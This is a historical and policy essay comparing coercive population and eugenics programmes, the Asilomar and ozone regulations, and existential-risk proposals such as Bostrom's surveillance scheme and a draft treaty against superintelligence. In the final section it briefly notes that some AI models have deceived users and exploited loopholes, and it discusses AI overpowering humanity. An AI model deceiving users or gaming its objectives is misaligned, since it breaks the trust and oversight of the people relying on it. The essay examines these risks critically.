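Women's health organisations did most to bring about the change. The International Women's Health Coalition, based in New York, and DAWN, a network of feminist researchers from poorer countries, helped build a common position beforehand and won places for activists on national delegations. Nafis Sadik, the Pakistani doctor who ran the conference, supported them, as did the Clinton administration. The Vatican fought them over abortion, although it too opposed coercive birth control.

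Population planners also had a practical reason to agree. Steven Sinding and two colleagues had calculated that in most of the countries they studied, meeting the unmet need for contraception would lower fertility by more than the government's target required. But the Cairo programme was not a treaty, and no court or inspector could enforce it.

### Peru puts quotas behind a consent form

Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, adopted the language of the Cairo conference while his government set quotas for sterilisations. Its programme for 1996 to 2000 promised "the unrestricted exercise of the right to reproductive health" (quoted in Aguirre-Lanegra and García Enríquez, 2026, *How law legitimized and later recharacterized forced sterilization in Peru*). A United Nations committee later put the number sterilised at no fewer than 314,000 women and 24,000 men, while other counts give about 270,000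 women. Most of those sterilised were Indigenous, poor, rural or unable to read, and many did not give free consent.

The programme's manual required counselling and a signed form, but it also told counsellors not to overwhelm women with information they did not need. Clinics had targets to meet. In October 1997 the director of one health centre ordered a worker to recruit two patients for sterilisation that month, and warned that failure would lead to a report seeking to end the worker's contract.

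Peru's Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the state, interviewed 56 women who had been through the programme. Thirty-five said they had signed an authorisation. Two of them had signed after the operation, and six under pressure or without knowing exactly what the document was. The health ministry told the Ombudsman that its targets were estimates of unmet demand, not quotas. "Unmet demand" was the term the Cairo conference had offered as the alternative to targets.

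In 1998 the ministry added a second counselling session, a 72-hour wait and a new form, but it left the targets largely in place. The consent rule did not constrain staff, because those who had to explain a woman's right to refuse could lose their jobs if too many refused. The US Congress drew the right lesson that October and barred American-funded family planning projects from setting quotas or paying staff for meeting them.

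### India's camps after the Emergency

India stopped setting national contraceptive targets in 1996, two years after the Cairo population conference. But state governments kept "expected levels of achievement", and the payments and camps continued. By 2013 surgeons were sterilising about 4 million people a year, nearly all of them women.

India had consent and safety rules for sterilization by 2014. In 2005 the Supreme Court had ordered states to use approved surgeons, complete a checklist for each patient and set up committees to monitor quality. National guidelines limited a surgeon to 30 operations a day. In November 2014 a surgeon in the state of Chhattisgarh sterilized 83 women in a few hours at a camp in a disused hospital. At least 13 women died after operations at that camp and others in the district. Officials blamed contaminated medicine, while many doctors suspected infection from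 dirty equipment.

These deaths are better evidence of dangerous haste than of force, since many of the women wanted to stop having children. The limit of 30 failed because the health department that should have enforced it was also trying to raise the number of operations. Chhattisgarh had honoured the same surgeon earlier that year for performing 50,000 sterilisations in his career.

India's Supreme Court ruled again on sterilisation in *Devika Biswas v. Union of India* (2016). Biswas, a health activist, had petitioned the court in 2012 after a surgeon sterilised 53 women by torchlight in a school in Bihar. The government recorded 363 deaths after sterilisation between 2010 and 2013. The court told the authorities to end the camps within three years and to stop setting sterilisation targets, even informal ones. It also required doctors to explain the operation in a language the patient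 understood and then give her about an hour to change her mind. In August 2021, after the deadline for ending the camps had passed, a surgeon at a camp in Chhattisgarh sterilised 101 women in a day.

### Apologies and payments

The governors of Virginia, North Carolina and California apologised for their states' eugenics programmes in 2002 and 2003. The states did not pay compensation until at least a decade later, when most of the victims had died.

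| State | Year approved | Payment per person | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 2013 | About $45,000 | 220 |
| Virginia | 2015 | $25,000 | First budget covered 16 |
| California | 2021 | $35,000 | Just over 100 |

North Carolina divided $10 million among the people whose claims it accepted, who made up about 3 per cent of the roughly 7,600 it had sterilised. It paid nothing to many others because a county welfare office or a local doctor had bypassed the official procedure and arranged their surgery without going through the state's Eugenics Board.

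California's compensation programme also covered women sterilised in its prisons. The state expected about 600 survivors to be eligible, but many were hard to find or had no records. The programme left out women sterilised at the Los Angeles county hospital, including Madrigal, because the state had not run it. A state can acknowledge a wrong by making such payments, but they come too late to deter the officials responsible.

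### Peru's courts and Celia Ramos

In Peru, consent paperwork helped protect the officials who had run the sterilisation campaign. Celia Ramos, a mother of three, died in 1997 after health workers sterilised her. In 2014 a prosecutor declined to charge Fujimori and the other main suspects, partly because the programme's manual provided for counselling and free choice. In 2016 prosecutors closed the Ramos case on the ground that she had signed the consent form. Peruvian courts have convicted individual doctors but none of the people who designed the programme, and Fujimori died in September 2024 without standing trial for it.

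In 2024, the United Nations committee on discrimination against women held Peru responsible for the sterilisations. In *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2025), published in March 2026, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the sterilisations were a state policy directed from the highest levels. It held Peru responsible for violating Ramos's rights to life, personal integrity and health. The court ordered Peru to pay reparations to her family, according to Newsday (2026), and to design the wider reparations policy that a Peruvian court had already required in 2022.

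The judges also ruled that Peru could not use time limits to avoid investigating Ramos's death. Their ruling conflicted with a Peruvian law of August 2024, which bars treating anything done before July 2002 as a crime against humanity and restores ordinary time limits for such cases. In December 2025 Peru's Supreme Court refused to apply the law in a case against doctors accused of sterilising women without consent, and ordered a new trial. By June 2026, according to press reports cited by Aguirre-Lanegra and García Enríquez, the body that disciplines Peru's judges had opened a preliminary inquiry into the five justices who made that decision.

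## Two warnings handled without coercing the public: gene splicing and the ozone layer, 1973 to 1990

Peru, India and the United States wrote their consent rules after officials had begun sterilising people. In the same decades, scientists also gave grave warnings about man-made epidemics and damage to the atmosphere. The binding limits that followed applied to laboratories and chemical companies.

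### Biologists stop their own experiments

By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another. They usually put this recombinant DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already faced this objection in 1971, when he was planning to splice genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a microbiologist telephoned to object, and Berg consulted colleagues and put off the riskiest step. Fredrickson had since run the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and written its rules on gene splicing, so he was judging events in which he had a part.

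In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The scientists admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Several were giving up experiments in their own field. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause, although nobody inspected them.

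Seven months later, about 150 scientists from thirteen countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended going ahead with most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The precautions would start strict and change as evidence came in.

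| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals | Gloves, air pressure kept low, weakened bacteria |
| High | New antibiotic resistance in the most dangerous germs | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste |

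They also advised against some experiments altogether for the time being, including any with toxin genes.

Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter. The scientists had selfish reasons to agree as well as public-spirited ones. The evening before, lawyers had described the lawsuits they might face and suggested that the government might make the rules for them.

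The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria. Under one standard, EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the spliced DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so a spill could still leave 10,000 cells carrying the DNA, which is why the guidelines combined weakened bacteria with secure rooms. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing federal funding. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

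### The citizens' board in Cambridge

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed City Hall for a hearing on gene splicing at Harvard and MIT. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 containment levels, and set up a review board of nine people, none of them a research scientist. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

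In City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had not chosen experts. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He had also rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because he expected them to fight over the neutral members. The residents he chose included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, and a doctor who specialised in infections. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury.

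In December 1976 the board recommended letting the research proceed with extra conditions. Vellucci's ban failed, and in February 1977 all nine councillors, including him, voted for the board's plan. Councillor Barbara Ackerman argued that the city could not stop scientists, who would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

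The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required EK2 bacteria for all P3 experiments and banned anything more hazardous. Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the public, and a city committee could inspect laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The provision that came closest to intruding on anyone's body required employers to try to monitor laboratory workers' gut bacteria, but the ordinance set no penalty for workers who refused.

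The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board. The rules did not drive the work away. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation helped the Boston area's biotechnology industry to operate, and the area now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world.

### Loosening the rules

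The NIH had promised to revise its guidelines often but had not provided a procedure for doing so, which left the rules almost frozen for thirty months. Fredrickson admits this mistake in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Meanwhile, evidence was accumulating about K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of the research. At a workshop in June 1977, specialists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Two British bacteriologists had presented experiments at Asilomar that supported the same conclusion, but few people there knew much about infectious disease.

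The revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments and set out how to make further changes. Anyone could propose a change, but the proposal had to be published at least thirty days before a public meeting of the NIH's advisory committee, which by then included more members from outside biology. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), the NIH lowered the precautions for K-12 in January 1980 and exempted most work with it in July 1981. In April 1981 two scientists proposed making all the rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17–3 to keep them binding on institutions that received NIH money.

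Commercial interests, like the evidence, favored looser rules. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms, and companies wanted to grow them in large quantities. The two influences are hard to separate, but the committee exempted the best-studied strain first and kept advance review for certain other experiments, which is roughly what one would expect if it were responding to evidence.

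### Who set the agenda

Berg chose the scientists who went to Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, told them in an open letter that biologists alone could not wisely regulate this work, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, an article by Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him and argues that the organisers reduced the question to accidental escapes from laboratories, the risk that biologists understood best. The conference left out ethics, biological weapons and the deliberate release of engineered crops, which later caused bitter disputes in many countries.

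Scientists also fought to keep control afterwards. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on DNA research in 1977 and 1978, but scientific organisations lobbied against them and none reached a vote in either house. Kennedy's complaint was fair of Asilomar but less so of the later rules, because the NIH held public hearings and Cambridge's residents imposed conditions that the scientists had not chosen. Other critics saw Asilomar as a pointless disruption of research, one of three competing accounts of it described in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

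The most dangerous gap in the rules was weapons. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to forbid gene splicing for biological warfare, reasoning that a 1972 international convention already did. The Soviet Union had joined that convention and was secretly breaking it. Its weapons scientists were engineering bacteria to resist antibiotics, the kind of experiment that Berg's letter had asked everyone to defer. The rules could not restrain these scientists because they depended on conscience and grants.

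### Spray cans and the stratosphere

In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe to handle. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they would therefore drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine:

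Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and then comes free again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Manufacturers objected that this was a hypothesis and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The doubts were reasonable at first. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 but did not restrict CFCs in refrigeration, and pressure for wider limits faded.

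In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted it. Scientists were still arguing about the cause in September 1987, when twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

The negotiators knew this figure might be wrong, so they built in ways to change it. Expert panels must report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the available substitutes. The panels on technology included engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who could tell which substitutes worked. After each report, governments can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list. If they cannot all agree, a two-thirds majority can bind every country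 without each having to ratify the change. In practice, they have always agreed. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, so producers in a country that stayed out would lose customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer ones agreed to pay poorer countries' added cost of switching to other chemicals. They pledged $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined, which both soon did.

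Measurements from aircraft tied the Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine within weeks of the signing. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. As evidence arrived, the limits on CFCs grew stricter and those on gene splicing grew looser, whereas China kept its limit on births long after the evidence had stopped supporting it.

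### Were these easy cases?

The Montreal Protocol helped to create the cheap CFC substitutes that people usually credit for its success. Makers of spray cans could already use other gases or a simple pump, but in 1987 nobody had good replacements for the CFCs used in many refrigerators or for cleaning electronics. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. The prospect of limits made the research worthwhile again.

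The low cost of cutting CFCs still mattered a great deal. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, so the government had little need to trust its rivals. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from most of the economy, and the governments that heard the Toronto warning in 1988 had no option nearly as favourable for cutting it.

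Gene splicing was in some ways an even easier case. The full pause lasted seven months, the NIH paid for most of the research it wanted to control, and the feared epidemic never came. The case shows that scientists can accept limits on their own work and later loosen them, but not that the limits prevented a disaster.

The source of the danger explains better than cost why nobody coerced the public. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments had no reason to search people's homes for spray cans, whereas births depend on decisions in millions of families. Cost alone is not enough to explain it, since India could have offered women a choice of contraceptives, as health workers later did in Matlab, but chose quotas and police instead. The organizations facing limits could also fight back. Unlike the men whom police took from Uttawar, DuPont and Harvard could challenge the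 evidence before a limit took effect, DuPont through its lobbyists and Harvard through its lawyers.

Even under the CFC rules, American courts eventually jailed some of the smugglers who brought large quantities of the banned gases into the United States in the mid-1990s. But people who already owned a refrigerator that used CFCs could keep it.

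## The charge that existential-risk thinking repeats this history, 2002 to 2026

The chemists who warned about the ozone layer asked governments to restrict a few gases. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described dangers that might call for much more. He called them existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and he included badly designed artificial intelligence among them. He was willing to consider force against some of them. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) quotes his view that if a country chose to develop microscopic robots able to destroy all life, its decision "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", and other countries could justifiably intervene pre-emptively.

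Critics of the field that grew from Bostrom's paper say its members reason much as the eugenicists and population planners did. These critics attribute to the field an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. The stakes exceed all others, so almost any cost is worth paying to lower the risk.
2. Ordinary politics is too slow or too ignorant to respond in time.
3. Only a few people understand the danger.
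4. Those people, or a state they advise, should therefore hold exceptional power.

This is the critics' reconstruction. The people they criticise accept different parts of it, and some of the critics accept parts of it too.

### Why the stakes seem to outweigh everything

The first premise often rests on a multiplication. If N people could live in the future and a measure lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, the measure's expected benefit is N × Δp lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still be born if humanity stays on Earth. Lowering the risk by one in a million would then be worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that even the tiniest reduction in this risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

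Cremer and Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes best known for studying existential risk, and they think the subject is vital. They object that nobody can estimate the small probabilities involved well. An error of one in a million in the probability would change the expected number of lives at stake by 10 billion, so a bad guess could justify almost any cruelty.

The same calculation can also count against cruelty. A dictatorship that could never be removed would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, so it is an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that worldwide surveillance cut the chance of extinction this century from 10 to 6 per cent but created a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject the surveillance.

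People can accept the premise without counting future generations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that advances in AI will cause human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of this. With 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The 10 per cent estimate comes from expert opinion, and nobody can check it against past cases.

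Other scholars doubt the threat itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. But an idea can appear first in fiction and still be true. Scher and colleagues base their case on how companies make AI. Engineers train a model without being able to set its goals directly or read them afterwards, and some models have deceived users and exploited loopholes despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

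### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He thought humanity had been lucky with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, any student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have prevented it by confiscating the materials.

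Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He set the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

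Bostrom distinguished several kinds of black ball. One might reward whichever state attacked first, and another might tempt millions of people into actions that are ruinous only in combination. Constant surveillance of individuals matters most for a weapon that anyone could make. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from using such a weapon. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, so police would have to stop each of them before they acted.

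He then described a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also predicted that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

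Bostrom accepted much of the second premise. He observed that governments had taken decades to agree on even limited nuclear disarmament, although everyone could see the danger. He contrasted this with a blogger who might publish a method of mass murder within days of a laboratory's discovery. Because a surveillance system would take years to build, he suggested that governments could build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admitted that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism".

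He attached several conditions to the argument:

- Whether the hypothesis is true remains an open question.
- The hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is.
- The reason covers only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.
- Designers could require several independent bodies to give permission before the system operates.
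- Governments might sensibly begin with narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories or leaving DNA synthesis to a few monitored companies.

He wrote that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could impose the remedy on everyone else, and that the remedy need not rely only on legitimate means, though he did not say that experts should rule.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that all this was a thought experiment. They point out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk and a popular magazine. In the box, which leaves out most of his conditions, Bostrom writes that a general defence against weapons anyone could make "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

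Readers may miss the conditions, which in any case matter less than they seem to, because officials could use a system built to catch mass murderers against anyone, just as the FBI extended its list of potential saboteurs to teachers and novelists. Forcing everyone to wear the device would coerce the public on a far larger scale than any earlier programme in this history.

### Whom a ban on AI research would bind

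In 2019, Bostrom mentioned AI as one of several possible black balls. Companies still need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models at the time, so governments that wanted to stop such training could inspect data centres and leave most people alone.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement and proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing. The more detailed proposal by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It measures the computing used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic calculations a computer performs.

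| Who | What the draft would require | What refusal could bring |
|---|---|---|
| States that join | Ban the development of superintelligence and admit inspectors | Sanctions, loss of AI hardware, or the measures in the last row |
| Developers | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and prior approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Shutdown and whatever penalties their state sets |
| Owners of clusters larger than 16 top-end chips | Keep the chips in monitored facilities | Investigation by the police |
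| AI and chip researchers | Do not carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research | Penalties severe enough to deter |
| States outside the treaty | Do not develop superintelligence, and lose access to members' AI chips | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack, as a last resort |

The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, so nobody could train another model like it, though people could keep using existing models. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the chip used as the standard, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect few hobbyists.

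The ban on research affects individuals more directly. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing would soon fail without it, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After t years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

and would fall below 10²², where nobody needs approval, in a little over four years. Eventually a home computer would be enough. The researchers say that watching everyone's computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They want to stop a few thousand specialists partly so that no government has a reason to build something like Bostrom's Panopticon.

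They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Under the draft treaty, officials from the United States and China could interview researchers who had worked on banned topics or in neighbouring fields, and governments could track their employment. The commentary on it cites prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets as a precedent, and suggests extending the idea of crimes against humanity to people who deliberately try to build superintelligence. By the test used in this history, the treaty would coerce these researchers as well as regulate their employers. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

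Under the draft plan, a body of technical experts would decide which research to prohibit and could change the definitions as the field developed. The plan would also treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so officials would need to prove only that someone had broken the limits, not what they were trying to build.

Scher and colleagues only partly accept the second premise. They argue that waiting is dangerous, but they want governments to negotiate the treaty and pass the necessary laws. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. They also cite a 2025 public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in".

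*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check that researchers obey such a ban, and takes no position on which research to forbid. It notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, and that AI will probably automate much of the research. If that happens, watching a small group of humans will reveal less, and inspectors will have to look more closely at what people ask existing AI systems to do.

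### Response risk and the public's judgement

Cremer and Kemp's most useful contribution is to assess the risk of a catastrophe together with response risk, the danger that measures against the catastrophe will themselves do serious harm. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority after a shock. Fear of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give its presidents sole power to order a nuclear attack and to greatly expand official secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after adjusting for the disaster's severity. The study is weaker evidence than the nuclear example, because badly prepared governments might both rely on emergency powers and lose more lives.

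Cremer and Kemp also criticised the field for being too reluctant to restrict technology. Some of its leading writers thought that stopping dangerous inventions was impossible or undesirable, and recommended building protective ones first. Cremer and Kemp saw no good reason to rule out bans and moratoriums. Four years later, MIRI proposed restrictions of this kind, but its proposal also provides for military attack, which is the kind of response risk they feared.

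They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on proposed measures, and ordinary people to approve them. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, and that the public often accepts less risk than its government does. They also point out that billionaires pay for much of the field. By December 2021 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had granted $196 million for work on the risks of AI.

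The earlier cases only partly support democratic control. Voters ended India's mass sterilisation because the campaign had threatened millions of them, but elected legislatures in Virginia and Sweden passed sterilisation laws aimed at small groups with little political influence. A cautious public might also demand severe measures, as Bostrom predicted it would after an attack. An assembly is therefore more likely to protect the public from universal surveillance than to protect a few thousand AI researchers from unfair prosecution, so the researchers would also need courts.

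### Eugenic ancestors

Harper argues that today's writers on extinction have inherited more from the eugenicists than they admit. Besides the warnings of Fisher and Huxley, he cites the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who imagined in 1923 that growing embryos outside the womb would save civilisation from the higher birth rates of "less desirable" people. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020), a history of ideas about extinction, praises Haldane and recommends "bioenhancement", but Harper found that the word "eugenics" appears nowhere in its 424 pages.

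Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a more direct link, because it lists "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks. By this he meant the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species became less intelligent, an idea close to Fisher's theory. Bostrom thought these pressures would matter little, because measured intelligence had been rising and genetic engineering would arrive long before evolution could have much effect.

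The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly in 2024 that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across all kinds of thinking, descends from eugenics through transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technology. They grouped transhumanism with six related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and held that people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse share the assumptions of these movements. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) places Gebru and Torres among scholars who reject such visions of the future and concentrate on present harms, such as surveillance, bias and exploited workers.

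None of this shows that the danger from AI is unreal, and Harper does not claim that it does. Lionel Penrose used Fisher's statistical methods to weaken the case for eugenics, so a eugenicist's ideas can serve opposite purposes. Harper calls preventing extinction a laudable aim and says that many eugenicists had noble aspirations too. He describes Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy contains the ingredients of a genocide as "rather hyperbolic."

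The ancestry of existential-risk thinking reveals more about what people want to save. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it survives comfortably for a billion years but never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. A government that adopted this definition might treat refusing enhancement as a threat to the species, which would be uncomfortably close to Huxley's thinking. But people can want to avoid being killed without holding any such theory. Gebru and Torres themselves urged engineers to build systems for defined tasks that they can test for safety, and to stop trying to build one that can do everything. MIRI's treaty would make a similar distinction, for a different reason.

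The people who now give the warning also differ from the American and British eugenicists, who wanted to limit other people's childbearing. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Many of them could lose their work under strict limits, as Paul Berg lost some of his experiments to the pause of 1974. Company leaders may not stand to lose in the same way. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. Both run companies that build frontier models, and such companies can benefit if a warning makes their products sound powerful or if expensive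 rules keep out smaller rivals. MIRI trains no frontier models, so its staff would give up less than the people they want to restrict.

### Who speaks for humanity

Critics of the third premise say that a small group has appointed itself to speak for everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark favour governance led by experts at the expense of wider democratic debate. This description does not fit the plan by Scher and colleagues well, because that plan gives governments the final say, although it is a problem which governments would have it.

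The political scientist Nathan Sears proposed in 2020 that states should make the survival of humanity a security goal alongside national security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome his stating openly what others had assumed, but they think the proposal is dangerous. One objection is that security measures usually answer a direct and immediate threat, whereas a risk is only a condition that makes future harm possible. A government can defeat an enemy but can never remove every condition for disaster, so measures against risk have no natural end. They also warn that whoever acts for "humanity" first decides what humanity needs, and that this power may pass to "a global security elite" drawn from already strong states.

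MIRI's draft treaty shows what they mean. Its executive council would begin with the United States and China and could admit others later. If either country attacked a data centre in a third country, it would sit on the council that reviewed the attack. Members would promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly and that no ban could work without these two countries. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the same council should review attacks. The treaty could give that task to judges from countries without frontier AI companies.

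Sears was also worried that states would keep thinking nationally. In later work he argued that great powers usually fail to act together against dangers to humanity, because each comes to see the danger as a question of its own security against the others. Bostrom's history of the atomic bomb fits this well. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear fission, and the American government responded by building the bomb. After the war, many of the scientists supported international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. People who warn a government that AI could overpower humanity may likewise persuade it to build that AI first.

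This counts against the critics' fourth step. In 1939 the government listened to the scientists, but exceptional power went to generals and officials with other aims. An AI researcher who hopes to advise a powerful state might have no more control over the result than Szilard did.

### The coercion that could come without a treaty

Inaction could also give a few people great power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They admit that tracking researchers and chips could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is more dangerous.

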